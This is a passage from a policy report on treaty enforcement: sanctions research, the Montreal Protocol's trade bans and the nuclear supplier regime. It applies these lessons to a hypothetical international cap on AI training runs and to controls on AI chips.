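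A threat is more believable when treaty members have a reason of their own to carry it out. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was credible because it kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Chip exporters might have a similar reason if the excluded state were a commercial or military rival, but then they might want to exclude it even if it complied. A treaty could instead compensate exporters for lost sales, so that the few states able to enforce it didn't bear the cost.

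Procedural rules can also raise q. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a government accused of a violation could veto both the ruling and the retaliation, and members authorised sanctions only once. The WTO reversed the rule in 1995, so retaliation now goes ahead unless every member objects. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that time without this change. They also explain why governments rarely want q or V to be very high. A leader who may need to protect an industry in the next recession prefers penalties large enough to prevent constant cheating but small enough to allow an occasional breach.

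### Management or enforcement?

In *On Compliance*, the law scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes (1993) argue that the attention to penalties is misplaced. They assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. A government negotiates a treaty to suit its interests, and once the treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely because reassessing every rule would take too much effort. Many breaches have causes other than a decision to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or staff to comply, or the necessary changes may take time. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can verify this tendency to comply empirically, but defend it as a useful assumption.

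On this view, the remedy for most breaches is help, negotiation and better reporting, and exclusion can be self-defeating. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't report fully without technical assistance. Suspending that assistance to punish them would have made compliance less likely.

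Chayes and Chayes describe economic and military sanctions as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, which is why states seldom use them. Their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, extends the criticism to membership sanctions such as suspension and expulsion. An expelled state no longer has to report under the treaty or admit its inspectors, so the remaining members may lose their best source of information about it, which would be a serious loss for a treaty that caps AI training.

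Membership sanctions are rare, but that alone doesn't show that exclusion fails, since a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Good Authority, a political science site, counts 101 suspensions from international organisations between 1939 and 2022, against 387 withdrawals in a dataset that goes back to 1914. *The Limits of Expulsion* (2025) examines why such sanctions are rare through the case of Russia, which has kept its membership of key institutions after openly defying their principles.

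States can also resolve a deliberate breach without excluding anyone. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that clearly violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and after years of talks the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes present the case as one of tolerance, but the United States had also threatened to withhold progress on future arms agreements, which the Soviet Union wanted, unless the dispute was resolved.

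Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and enforcement is rare, but they dispute the conclusion that enforcement matters little. A school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier music. Likewise, states that can't enforce demanding treaties will mostly sign ones that require little. Their high compliance with those treaties is no evidence of how they would behave under a stricter one. Downs and colleagues therefore propose measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

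Their model has two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. If one cheats on an agreed cut, both return to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods. Sustaining a 5 percent cut requires a threat of only two such periods. But as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation, so larger cuts require longer punishments. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, including a 5 percent interest rate. The existence of a ceiling matters more, because it means that suspending a treaty's own benefits may not be enough to protect a demanding rule. Members may have to withhold something else they control, which is the argument for cross-countermeasures.

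Downs and colleagues hold that a penalty must at least offset what the violator gained, whether or not it matches the harm to others. This standard conflicts with the WTO's principle of proportionality, which ties the penalty to that harm.

The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues offer fits their argument but doesn't prove it. Trade commitments and trade enforcement both became stronger in the 1990s, but that doesn't establish that one required the other. The record on oil tankers is more specific. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. The MARPOL treaty then required special ballast tanks, and a ship without the right certificate could be detained in port, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But a missing tank is much easier to detect than a discharge at sea, so the probability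 of detection rose along with the penalty. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not typical, and that some deep arms reductions around the end of the Cold War had no provisions for enforcement. They also grant that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

The two schools disagree less when the reason for a breach is taken into account. Raising p, q or V has no effect on a government that is unable to comply, but it matters to one that could comply and would rather not. A state whose developers plan and pay for a training run at three times the agreed cap probably belongs in the second group. A dispute over how to count the operations in a run just above the cap would be closer to the cases Chayes and Chayes have in mind.

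Downs and colleagues suggest that a treaty might achieve deeper cooperation by admitting only states that are unlikely to cheat. But an agreement that relies on exclusion may then have too few members to ever reach the tipping point.

### The record of sanctions

The best-known count of how often economic sanctions succeed is by the economists Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. In their 1990 edition, they examined 115 cases since 1914 and judged 34 percent successful. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so a partial result could qualify.

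In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed their 40 successes and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to direct or indirect military force, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. He argued that six were not economic sanctions and that three were too unclear to judge. Elliott defended the original coding. Part of the disagreement, which no scoring system can settle, is about how much credit sanctions deserve when a state uses them alongside force.

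More recent estimates are also modest. *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024, working draft) cites a 2023 survey that puts the success rate of sanctions at about 25 percent. It adds that sanctions by several states work better than sanctions by one, especially when an international organisation is involved.

Counting only imposed sanctions probably understates what threats can do. Such a count would leave out the tariffs Europe threatened over steel, because the United States gave in before they were imposed. For this reason, a later dataset by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, with 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, includes threats that were never carried out. Even so, the general success rates are a poor guide to how well sanctions would work under a treaty. Many of these sanctions punished conduct that no shared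 agreement covered, and few aimed to bring an outsider into one.

Suspension from an international organisation is closer to outcasting in the sense used here. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied suspensions for democratic backsliding, including coups and seriously flawed elections, which make up more than half of all suspensions. Suspended states received worse political risk scores, lost investor confidence and often faced further sanctions from other organisations. It is difficult to separate the effect of a suspension from that of the coup that provoked it, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas modelled the two separately to try to do this. They found that suspension had no effect on the level of democracy, the time until the next election or the chance of civil war. A suspended state usually loses its votes and its place at meetings but keeps its trade. That loss is small for a government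 that would have to give up power to reverse it.

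## Did trade restrictions make the Montreal Protocol work?

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, directly threatens states with trade restrictions. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the upper-atmosphere ozone that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and to make electronics. The treaty took effect in January 1989 and at first required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Later changes required a complete phase-out.

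By 1993, world production and consumption of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) had fallen by about 60 percent. The treaty achieved universal ratification in 2009, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. It is harder to say how much of this success came from the trade restrictions.

### What Article 4 bans

Article 4 of the treaty bans trade in the controlled chemicals between parties and non-parties. The Ozone Secretariat of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which administers the treaty, publishes the current wording in *Article 4*. It sets a separate starting date for each group of chemicals. These are the dates for the main groups.

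| Chemicals | Ban on imports from non-parties | Ban on exports to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs, which had no known uses | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
| HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate but spares the ozone layer | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |

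The treaty gives no calendar dates for the 1993 and 1995 bans, only a delay of one year after an amendment takes effect. The months for these bans come from *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The original export ban applied only to developing countries. Developed countries could have kept selling to countries outside the treaty after 1993, but would have had to count those sales as their own consumption. Later amendments extended the ban to every party.

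Parties also had to ban imports from non-parties of some finished goods that contained CFCs or halons. A list of six categories, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers, took effect in May 1992. Parties that had not objected to the list then had a year to impose the ban. The parties never drew up lists for products containing the chemicals added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the benefit to the ozone layer no longer seemed worth the effort.

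The treaty also left open a ban on goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. Such a ban could have covered anything from circuit boards to frozen food. In 1993 an expert panel reported that detecting traces would be very expensive in some of these goods and impossible in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, because none would remain. The parties took the panel's advice and did not impose the ban.

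Article 4 lets a non-party keep trading if a meeting of the parties finds, from data the state has submitted, that it fully complies with the controls. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that by the end of 1995, a committee of the parties had examined data from 22 states and accepted 13 as qualifying. However, a state that has ratified the Protocol but not a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added.

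Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and must not offer new subsidies or credit for equipment that would help produce them. These rules exempt equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and technology for developing alternatives, so parties can still help non-parties reduce the damage.

### Two purposes

The OECD study identifies two purposes for the trade restrictions. The first was to persuade more states to join. A member could phase out CFCs gradually, while a non-party that ignored the controls would lose its entire supply from members. The second was to keep industry from relocating. Without the import ban, a chemical company could have moved its factory to a non-party and shipped CFCs back to its old customers, which would have given the non-party a new industry without helping the ozone layer.

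Negotiators later disagreed about the restrictions' main purpose. Some believed it was to maximise membership, while others believed it was to prevent relocation and regarded wider membership as a side effect. If the second group is right, the restrictions could have succeeded without persuading any state to join.

The OECD found very few documented cases of companies relocating to escape the controls. This is weak evidence that the trade bans prevented relocation, because companies had little to gain by moving once nearly every possible host country had joined the protocol. Cheap substitutes also gave companies less reason to keep making CFCs anywhere.

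### Why did states join?

South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the strongest evidence that the trade threat worked. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its costs of switching to substitutes well above the aid it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty's provisions on goods threatened its access to the American and European markets.

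Many of these goods contained no CFCs, because factories used the chemicals only to clean the circuits. The parties could have blocked these goods only by banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, a measure they abandoned as impractical in 1993. South Korea therefore seems to have joined partly because of a threat that the other parties could not have carried out. The OECD adds that South Korea had other reasons to join, including technical help, a ten-year grace period and clear signs that large multinationals were giving up CFCs.

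India and China, which together had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, are the strongest evidence against the claim that the trade threat made the Protocol work. Both said they would join only if they received enough financial help. The parties responded at their London meeting in June 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. They set its budget for 1991 to 1993 at $160 million, with another $80 million for India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

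The timing suggests that the money mattered for other developing countries too. The 1987 text included the trade restrictions and the grace period, which applied to developing countries consuming less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. Yet apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting, and membership rose quickly afterwards. The OECD concludes that the grace period and trade restrictions were clearly not enough by themselves. But at the time of the London meeting, the import ban had been in force for only six months and the export ban was more than two years away, so governments had barely begun to feel the restrictions.

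Compliance was also becoming cheaper. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. In 1989 it expected non-fluorocarbon alternatives to replace 32 percent of CFCs by 2000, and by 1993 it had raised this estimate to 49 percent. Some changes also saved money. Texas Instruments cut its annual cleaning costs by over $300,000 by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

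Cheap substitutes can explain why states were willing to give up CFCs, but not why they accepted a treaty obligation to do so. Both the substitutes and the Fund probably also made the trade threat more effective, because a smaller penalty is enough to persuade a state when joining costs less. The OECD considers it impossible to separate these factors' contributions. In its account, the Fund brought in India and China, and the shrinking market outside the treaty then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else, much as in the tipping model. Victor also credits both the trade sanctions and the Fund.

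Ratification of the Protocol's amendments provides a rough test of whether trade restrictions attract members. By September 1997, 163 parties had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London amendment of 1990 and only 72 the Copenhagen amendment of 1992. London's trade bans covered chemicals in wide industrial use, while the only Copenhagen ban then in force covered HBFCs, which had no known use. London's higher count is consistent with trade restrictions attracting members, but Copenhagen was also two years newer, and 47 parties still had not ratified London four years after its bans began.

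The Kigali Amendment, the most recent, is a better test because its trade restrictions have not started. Governments adopted it in October 2016 to reduce HFCs, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. Its ban on trade with non-parties will begin only on 1 January 2033 (United Nations, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2016). The ban also requires at least 70 ratifications (United Nations notification, 2017), a number the amendment passed long ago. The Central African Republic became the 168th country to ratify in October 2025 (International Institute of Refrigeration, *The Central African Republic joins global effort against climate change*, 2025).

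The Kigali Amendment gained 168 ratifications in nine years with no trade ban in force. The original Protocol, whose import ban began in 1990, took ten years to reach 163. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the Kigali negotiators could build on a universal treaty and an established fund. Governments also know that the ban is coming and may have ratified early to avoid it. Still, states seem willing to join without a ban in force, at least when the treaty offers other benefits.

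Statistical work has not settled the question. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, note that economists have produced few rigorous causal studies of the Protocol. They found that countries in more regional trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments faster, especially when the agreements had clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. They suggest that governments hurried to protect their gains from trade. This is evidence that broad trade deals, which cover far more goods than Article 4 does, influenced states that had already joined the Protocol.

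The same study found that new trade agreements tended to increase consumption of several of these chemicals relative to the Protocol's limits, although most countries stayed within those limits. For many of the chemicals, clauses in the agreements that dealt with them offset or reversed the increase, whether or not the other side could enforce the clauses through dispute settlement.

The trade restrictions probably mattered most to countries such as South Korea, which depended on exports to the treaty's parties and had less bargaining power than India or China. India and China, the two largest developing countries, joined only after the parties had offered money.

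### What happened to members in breach?

Article 4 is aimed at non-parties. The treaty has a separate, much gentler procedure for parties that don't comply. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) lets another party or the Secretariat raise a suspected breach, and lets a party report itself. An Implementation Committee of ten parties looks into the causes and seeks an "amicable solution". The committee can only make recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties, which includes every member, decides what to do.

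In 1992, the parties agreed on three kinds of response to non-compliance, listed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken*. They can offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend specific rights under the treaty, including trade, access to technology, and money from the Fund.

Five former communist countries were the first to test the procedure. In 1995, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine warned that they could not stop using CFCs by the 1996 deadline and asked for another five years. Russia wanted the Meeting of the Parties to decide directly, but the request went to the Committee, which treated it as an admission by each country that it expected not to comply. The Committee told Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to produce plans for returning to compliance. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the treaty, made its aid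 depend on the Committee's approval of these plans. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its baseline data, and supplied the full figures only when the Committee made them a condition of approving its plan.

Trade was more contentious because Russia, the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union, hoped to earn foreign currency by selling recycled chemicals abroad. The Committee proposed to restrict exports from Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the chemicals, agreed, but Russia objected. The final decision barred Russia from re-exporting its chemicals through other former Soviet states, but did not clearly stop it from selling directly to developing countries. The meeting adopted the decision "by consensus", although Russia dissented.

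Victor writes that the decision was, depending on how one reads it, the first substantial use of trade sanctions under the Protocol. It restricted some of Russia's exports but left Russia free to trade with developing countries and other former Soviet states. From July 1996, Russia limited its exports to these two groups. Russia was still out of compliance that year, and the OECD expected it to be out of compliance in 1997 too. The parties' main response was to recommend international aid.

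Neither Victor's account, which ends in 1995, nor the OECD's, which ends in 1997, records a formal suspension of any party's trading rights. No later suspension appears to be on record either, though this doesn't prove there was none. Recent cases have followed the cooperative pattern. In 2025, for example, Israel reported exceeding its HCFC limit and said it was working on a plan to return to compliance, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations*.

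Threats against members have sometimes worked. After Mauritania repeatedly failed to report its baseline data, the Committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled the country to money from the Fund and a longer phase-out. Mauritania supplied the data within days. But this obligation was easy to meet, and Victor finds that the Committee had the most influence in such cases.

Victor traces the procedure's weakness partly to the trade restrictions. Many developing countries had joined the protocol to avoid the restrictions, without knowing how they would comply, so they resisted a tough procedure that might later condemn them. The United States also became less enthusiastic because it didn't want to be found in breach over its contributions to the Fund. In 1997, the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports of the chemicals, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade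 with any party that failed to set up a licensing system.

### Smuggling and hidden production

A black market in CFCs developed in the mid-1990s. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still needed CFCs to service them, and the smuggled chemicals were cheaper than the alternatives. The OECD cites a remark in The Economist that for a time only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami, and an estimate that 20,000 tonnes were traded illegally each year.

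Most of the opportunities for this smuggling arose in trade between members, not in trade with non-members. Developing countries could legally go on producing CFCs for years, and developed countries could still make some to supply them. Smugglers also labelled new CFCs as recycled, because trade in recycled chemicals was exempt from the limits. Others declared that a shipment was only passing through a country and then sold it there. The black market is therefore evidence that people evaded the limits on members' production, but it is weaker evidence on whether they evaded the ban on trade with non-members.

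A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. In a 2019 study, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Lundberg and colleagues cite that study as evidence that China violated its commitments by increasing production and consumption. The emissions show that illegal factories could operate on a large scale inside a member state, but not that the Chinese government approved of the production.

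The parties responded without cutting off trade. They commissioned studies of the treaty's weaknesses, and their later decisions focused on sharing information about illegal trade and filling gaps in atmospheric monitoring, according to the *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime.

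One briefing describes a growing illegal trade in HFCs, much of it through online marketplaces. A recent international customs operation reported 115 percent more seizures of HFCs and ozone-depleting chemicals than the previous one, although better enforcement could explain some of the rise. In a review of 100 national licensing systems, only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, which the treaty makes compulsory, and only 29 issued a licence for each shipment. European industry estimated in 2022 that illegal HFCs might make up as much as 30 percent of the market. Legal producers have an interest in a high figure, but the Environmental Investigation Agency also believes that HFC smuggling could exceed the earlier smuggling of CFCs.

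### Could AI chips be withheld in the same way?

The early negotiations focused on a few developed countries that made most of the world's CFCs, and production of advanced AI chips is similarly concentrated. But a ban on new chips works more slowly than a ban on CFCs, because chips already delivered keep working, whereas CFC users needed fresh supplies to service their equipment. Rented cloud compute is more like CFCs, since users depend on continued supply.

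The ban on CFC trade cost members relatively little, since they were giving up the chemicals anyway. A chip embargo would cost the enforcing states more, because they want their chip industries to grow.

Substitutes would also make an AI agreement easier to break, because a country that develops its own AI chips can train larger models without fear of losing foreign supplies. Under the Montreal Protocol, substitutes had the opposite effect, since a country that replaced CFCs with a harmless chemical no longer had a reason to break the treaty.

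An AI agreement could face the same difficulty as the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs. Members might want to refuse software or drug designs produced with a model that broke a training cap, but these products would often carry no reliable trace of the model. Also, unlike illegal CFC-11 production, an oversized training run doesn't release a gas that foreign scientists can measure.

The exemption for compliant non-parties would be easier to copy. Members could sell chips to a non-member that observed the training cap and let them verify this, so states that didn't want to build dangerous models could keep their supply without joining. The Montreal parties could use a country's reported data to decide whether to exempt it. For AI, members would probably need to inspect the country's data centres, and a government that had refused to join might also refuse inspections.

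The Multilateral Fund would be much harder to reproduce on a useful scale. Its first three-year budget, including the money for India and China, was $240 million. A government that expects large AI models to strengthen its economy and armed forces would probably want far more than that to give them up.

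## What has conditional supply achieved for nuclear technology?

Nuclear suppliers have a harder task than the parties to the Montreal Protocol, because they want to keep selling reactors and fuel without helping anyone build a bomb. AI chips pose the same difficulty, since most of their uses are harmless. Nuclear suppliers deal with it by selling only to buyers that accept inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has required this since 1970, and supplier governments later added stricter conditions of their own.

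### The bargain

Under the NPT, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and material records that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

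Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as printed by UNODA, forbids parties to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, unless safeguards cover the nuclear material involved. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

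Article IV sets no quantities or prices, so a state that complies with the treaty can't demand a particular reactor from a particular supplier. Article III.2 also treated non-parties fairly leniently. A state outside the treaty could buy a foreign reactor if it accepted inspections of that reactor and its fuel, and could still run other facilities without inspection, while a non-nuclear-weapon state inside the treaty had to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. The Montreal Protocol was stricter, since it exempted non-parties from its trade restrictions only if they fully complied with its terms.

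### From treaty clause to export licence

The NPT doesn't define "especially designed or prepared" equipment. Fifteen actual or potential supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. According to the Zangger Committee's own account, reproduced in NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the IAEA published the committee's list in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the NPT also had to promise not to divert the material to weapons, and not to re-export listed goods to another non-party unless that state accepted safeguards too.

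The committee's decisions are not binding under international law. Each member tells the others that it accepts the list and then applies it through its own export laws, so a company selling a listed pump applies to its own government for a licence. The committee now has 39 members and still revises the list. In November 2025 it clarified that the controls on heavy water, which some reactors need to run, apply only when the buyer wants it for a reactor.

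India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT and so had not broken it. It called the test a peaceful explosion, while Canada considered it a betrayal of the terms of supply. In 1975 seven supplier governments, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to tighten the terms of nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

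The group published its first guidelines in 1978. Suppliers were to obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government, control re-exports, and take particular care with enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb.

The NSG is an arrangement among governments that is not based on a treaty. This suited its early membership, because France was then outside the NPT and could not easily have joined a body whose job was to interpret that treaty. The group decides by consensus and has no secretariat or general budget. Japan distributes its documents, and Germany hosts its website. In May 2026 the group's chair, Argentina, told the NPT's review conference that the guidelines are voluntary and that members apply them through national law (Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). Because the arrangement is informal, members can change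 the control lists without parliamentary ratification, as they did after their meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025. But no member can take another to a tribunal over a sale that breaks the guidelines.

The group does not decide on individual licences either. Its main protection against undercutting is that members share their refusals. When a member refuses to license a dual-use item (one with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses), it notifies the others, and they agree to consult it before approving the same sale.

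### Tighter rules after each failure

The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991. It resumed work because Iraq, although a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines didn't cover and used them to make equipment that was on the trigger list. In 1992 the members adopted a second list, for dual-use goods. They also agreed to supply trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had safeguards on all its present and future nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards.

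The second change mattered more to non-parties. India, Pakistan and Israel all had facilities closed to inspectors, so none of them could now buy a new reactor from a member that followed the rule. The suppliers had formed something close to a closed trading club, although an outsider could still buy if it accepted the same inspections as a party. An equivalent rule for AI would require a buyer to open all its large data centres to inspection, including those with no imported chips.

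The rules for violators depend more on judgement. Since 1994, members have agreed to refuse a sale unless they are satisfied that it won't contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer belongs to the NPT. In 2005 they added a procedure for suspending supplies to a country in breach of its safeguards agreement, but each government still decides for itself whether to suspend.

The NSG states, in a description of its record included in NPT Briefing Book, that members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. If this is accurate, the exclusion has mainly affected the states it was meant to affect. But members keep their licensing discussions confidential, and some non-members have long complained that the group denies them technology under rules they had no part in writing.

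Exclusion hurt India's civilian programme. A 1978 US law required full-scope safeguards for American nuclear exports, which ended American fuel supplies to the power station at Tarapur. France took over in the 1980s, and China delivered fuel in 1995. Russia did so in 2001, over the objections of most other NSG members. India's other reactors relied on domestic uranium, which ran short, and by 2008 they were working at roughly half their capacity. India still did not join the NPT or give up its weapons, and it tested again in May 1998.

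### The exemption for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would resume civilian nuclear trade, which required an exception to the 1992 rule. The NSG agreed to one in September 2008. Members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian facilities, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (2008) summary of the decision.

In return, India had offered to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and accept safeguards on the civilian side, which was to include 14 of its 22 power reactors. It would also continue its moratorium on testing, follow the NSG's guidelines in its own exports, and support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.

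Supporters argued that the exemption would bring more reactors under inspection. India already had nuclear weapons, so the rule could no longer prevent it from getting them. India also couldn't realistically join the NPT, because the 1967 cut-off meant it would have to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and disarm, which no Indian government was willing to do. Supporters also pointed out that India, unlike Pakistan, had not been a source of weapons technology for other countries.

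Opponents replied that the suppliers were giving India most of what NPT members received for renouncing nuclear weapons, without asking it to renounce them. They also argued that imported fuel would leave more of India's scarce uranium for its eight uninspected reactors and its weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tougher terms, including an automatic end to supply if India tested again, but the statement provides only for consultations. The uranium objection is strong because fuel is interchangeable and safeguards on one reactor do not limit what happens in another. But the exemption did secure inspections that the stricter rule had not secured in sixteen years.

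The damage to the rule's credibility is harder to judge. China, which had joined the NSG in 2004, confirmed in 2010 that it would build two more reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, a country without full-scope safeguards. China said the sale was covered by an agreement made before it joined. Many other members disagreed, but the group took no action. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described the country's nuclear export controls as stringent. The India exemption made it harder for Washington to object to the Pakistani sale, though China might have gone ahead anyway.

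The worst predictions did not come true. No party left the NPT in the decade after 2008 to seek the terms India had received. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group withdrew part of the concession by agreeing that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology should be NPT parties.

Supplier countries weakened a general rule partly for the sake of trade with India, but American companies gained little. Almost two decades later, that trade had barely begun for American reactor builders. India imported uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan and others, but a 2010 law kept private foreign companies away by making equipment suppliers liable for accidents. India has only recently eased that law and opened the sector to private companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026).

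### What the IAEA can withhold

Suppliers can stop providing reactors and fuel, but the IAEA has much less to take away. Its aid consists mostly of training, advice and equipment for purposes such as cancer treatment, farming and reactor safety. Under the agency's Statute, the 35-member Board of Governors can reduce or suspend this aid when a state breaks its safeguards obligations, and can ask the state to return materials and equipment it was supplied. The General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures are forms of internal outcasting. The Board can also report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose much heavier penalties.

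North Korea shows how little the loss of aid may matter. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's declared plutonium did not match their samples, and the agency asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended all technical assistance except medical projects, and three days later North Korea left the agency.

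The timing suggests that the suspension prompted the departure, but the dispute had been getting worse for over a year, and North Korea might have left anyway. The aid was too small to change the government's mind about plutonium. The departure illustrates Chayes and Chayes's warning that punishing a member can make the others lose access to information. The agency maintained that it still had a right to inspect because North Korea remained a party to the NPT, but North Korea disputed this.

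An offer of supply achieved more with North Korea, which froze its plutonium facilities under an October 1994 agreement with the United States in return for regular deliveries of fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. The treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice and doesn't require a departing state to return what it imported as a member.

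In 2007 the Board also halted or restricted 22 of the IAEA's 55 aid projects in Iran, which continued to enrich uranium.

Evidence also suggests that the agency should be more careful about what it offers. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that states receiving IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Such aid gives the agency something to withdraw later, but by then the recipient's engineers have already learned from it.

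### Does denying supplies prevent weapons programmes?

States that pursue nuclear weapons usually get help from other governments, companies and smuggling networks, according to Carnegie's (2010) summary of a discussion with the researchers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright. If so, weapons should be harder to build when suppliers refuse to help.

Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that even ordinary civilian help is risky. He statistically analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that states receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This suggests that the reward in Article IV of the NPT makes the treaty's main rule easier to break. An AI treaty that rewarded compliance with chips would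 run a similar risk. However, cause and effect are hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. A signed agreement also doesn't always lead to a delivered reactor.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the link between nuclear energy and proliferation is overstated. He accepts that energy programmes give a state more technical capacity to build weapons, but argues that they also attract attention, which makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, and give the state more to lose from sanctions. A country whose nuclear power stations need foreign fuel is easier to threaten with sanctions than one with no nuclear power stations. Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, since Fuhrmann counted agreements to cooperate and Miller studied energy programmes.

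The physicist R. Scott Kemp doubts that denial can work for much longer. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his argument that policymakers rely too heavily on restricting access to technology for making nuclear fuel because they wrongly believe that most countries need foreign supplies. His main example is the gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium. He thinks many countries could now develop a basic version themselves. If he is right, the 1992 rule still causes some useful delay, but the delay gets shorter the longer a technology has existed.

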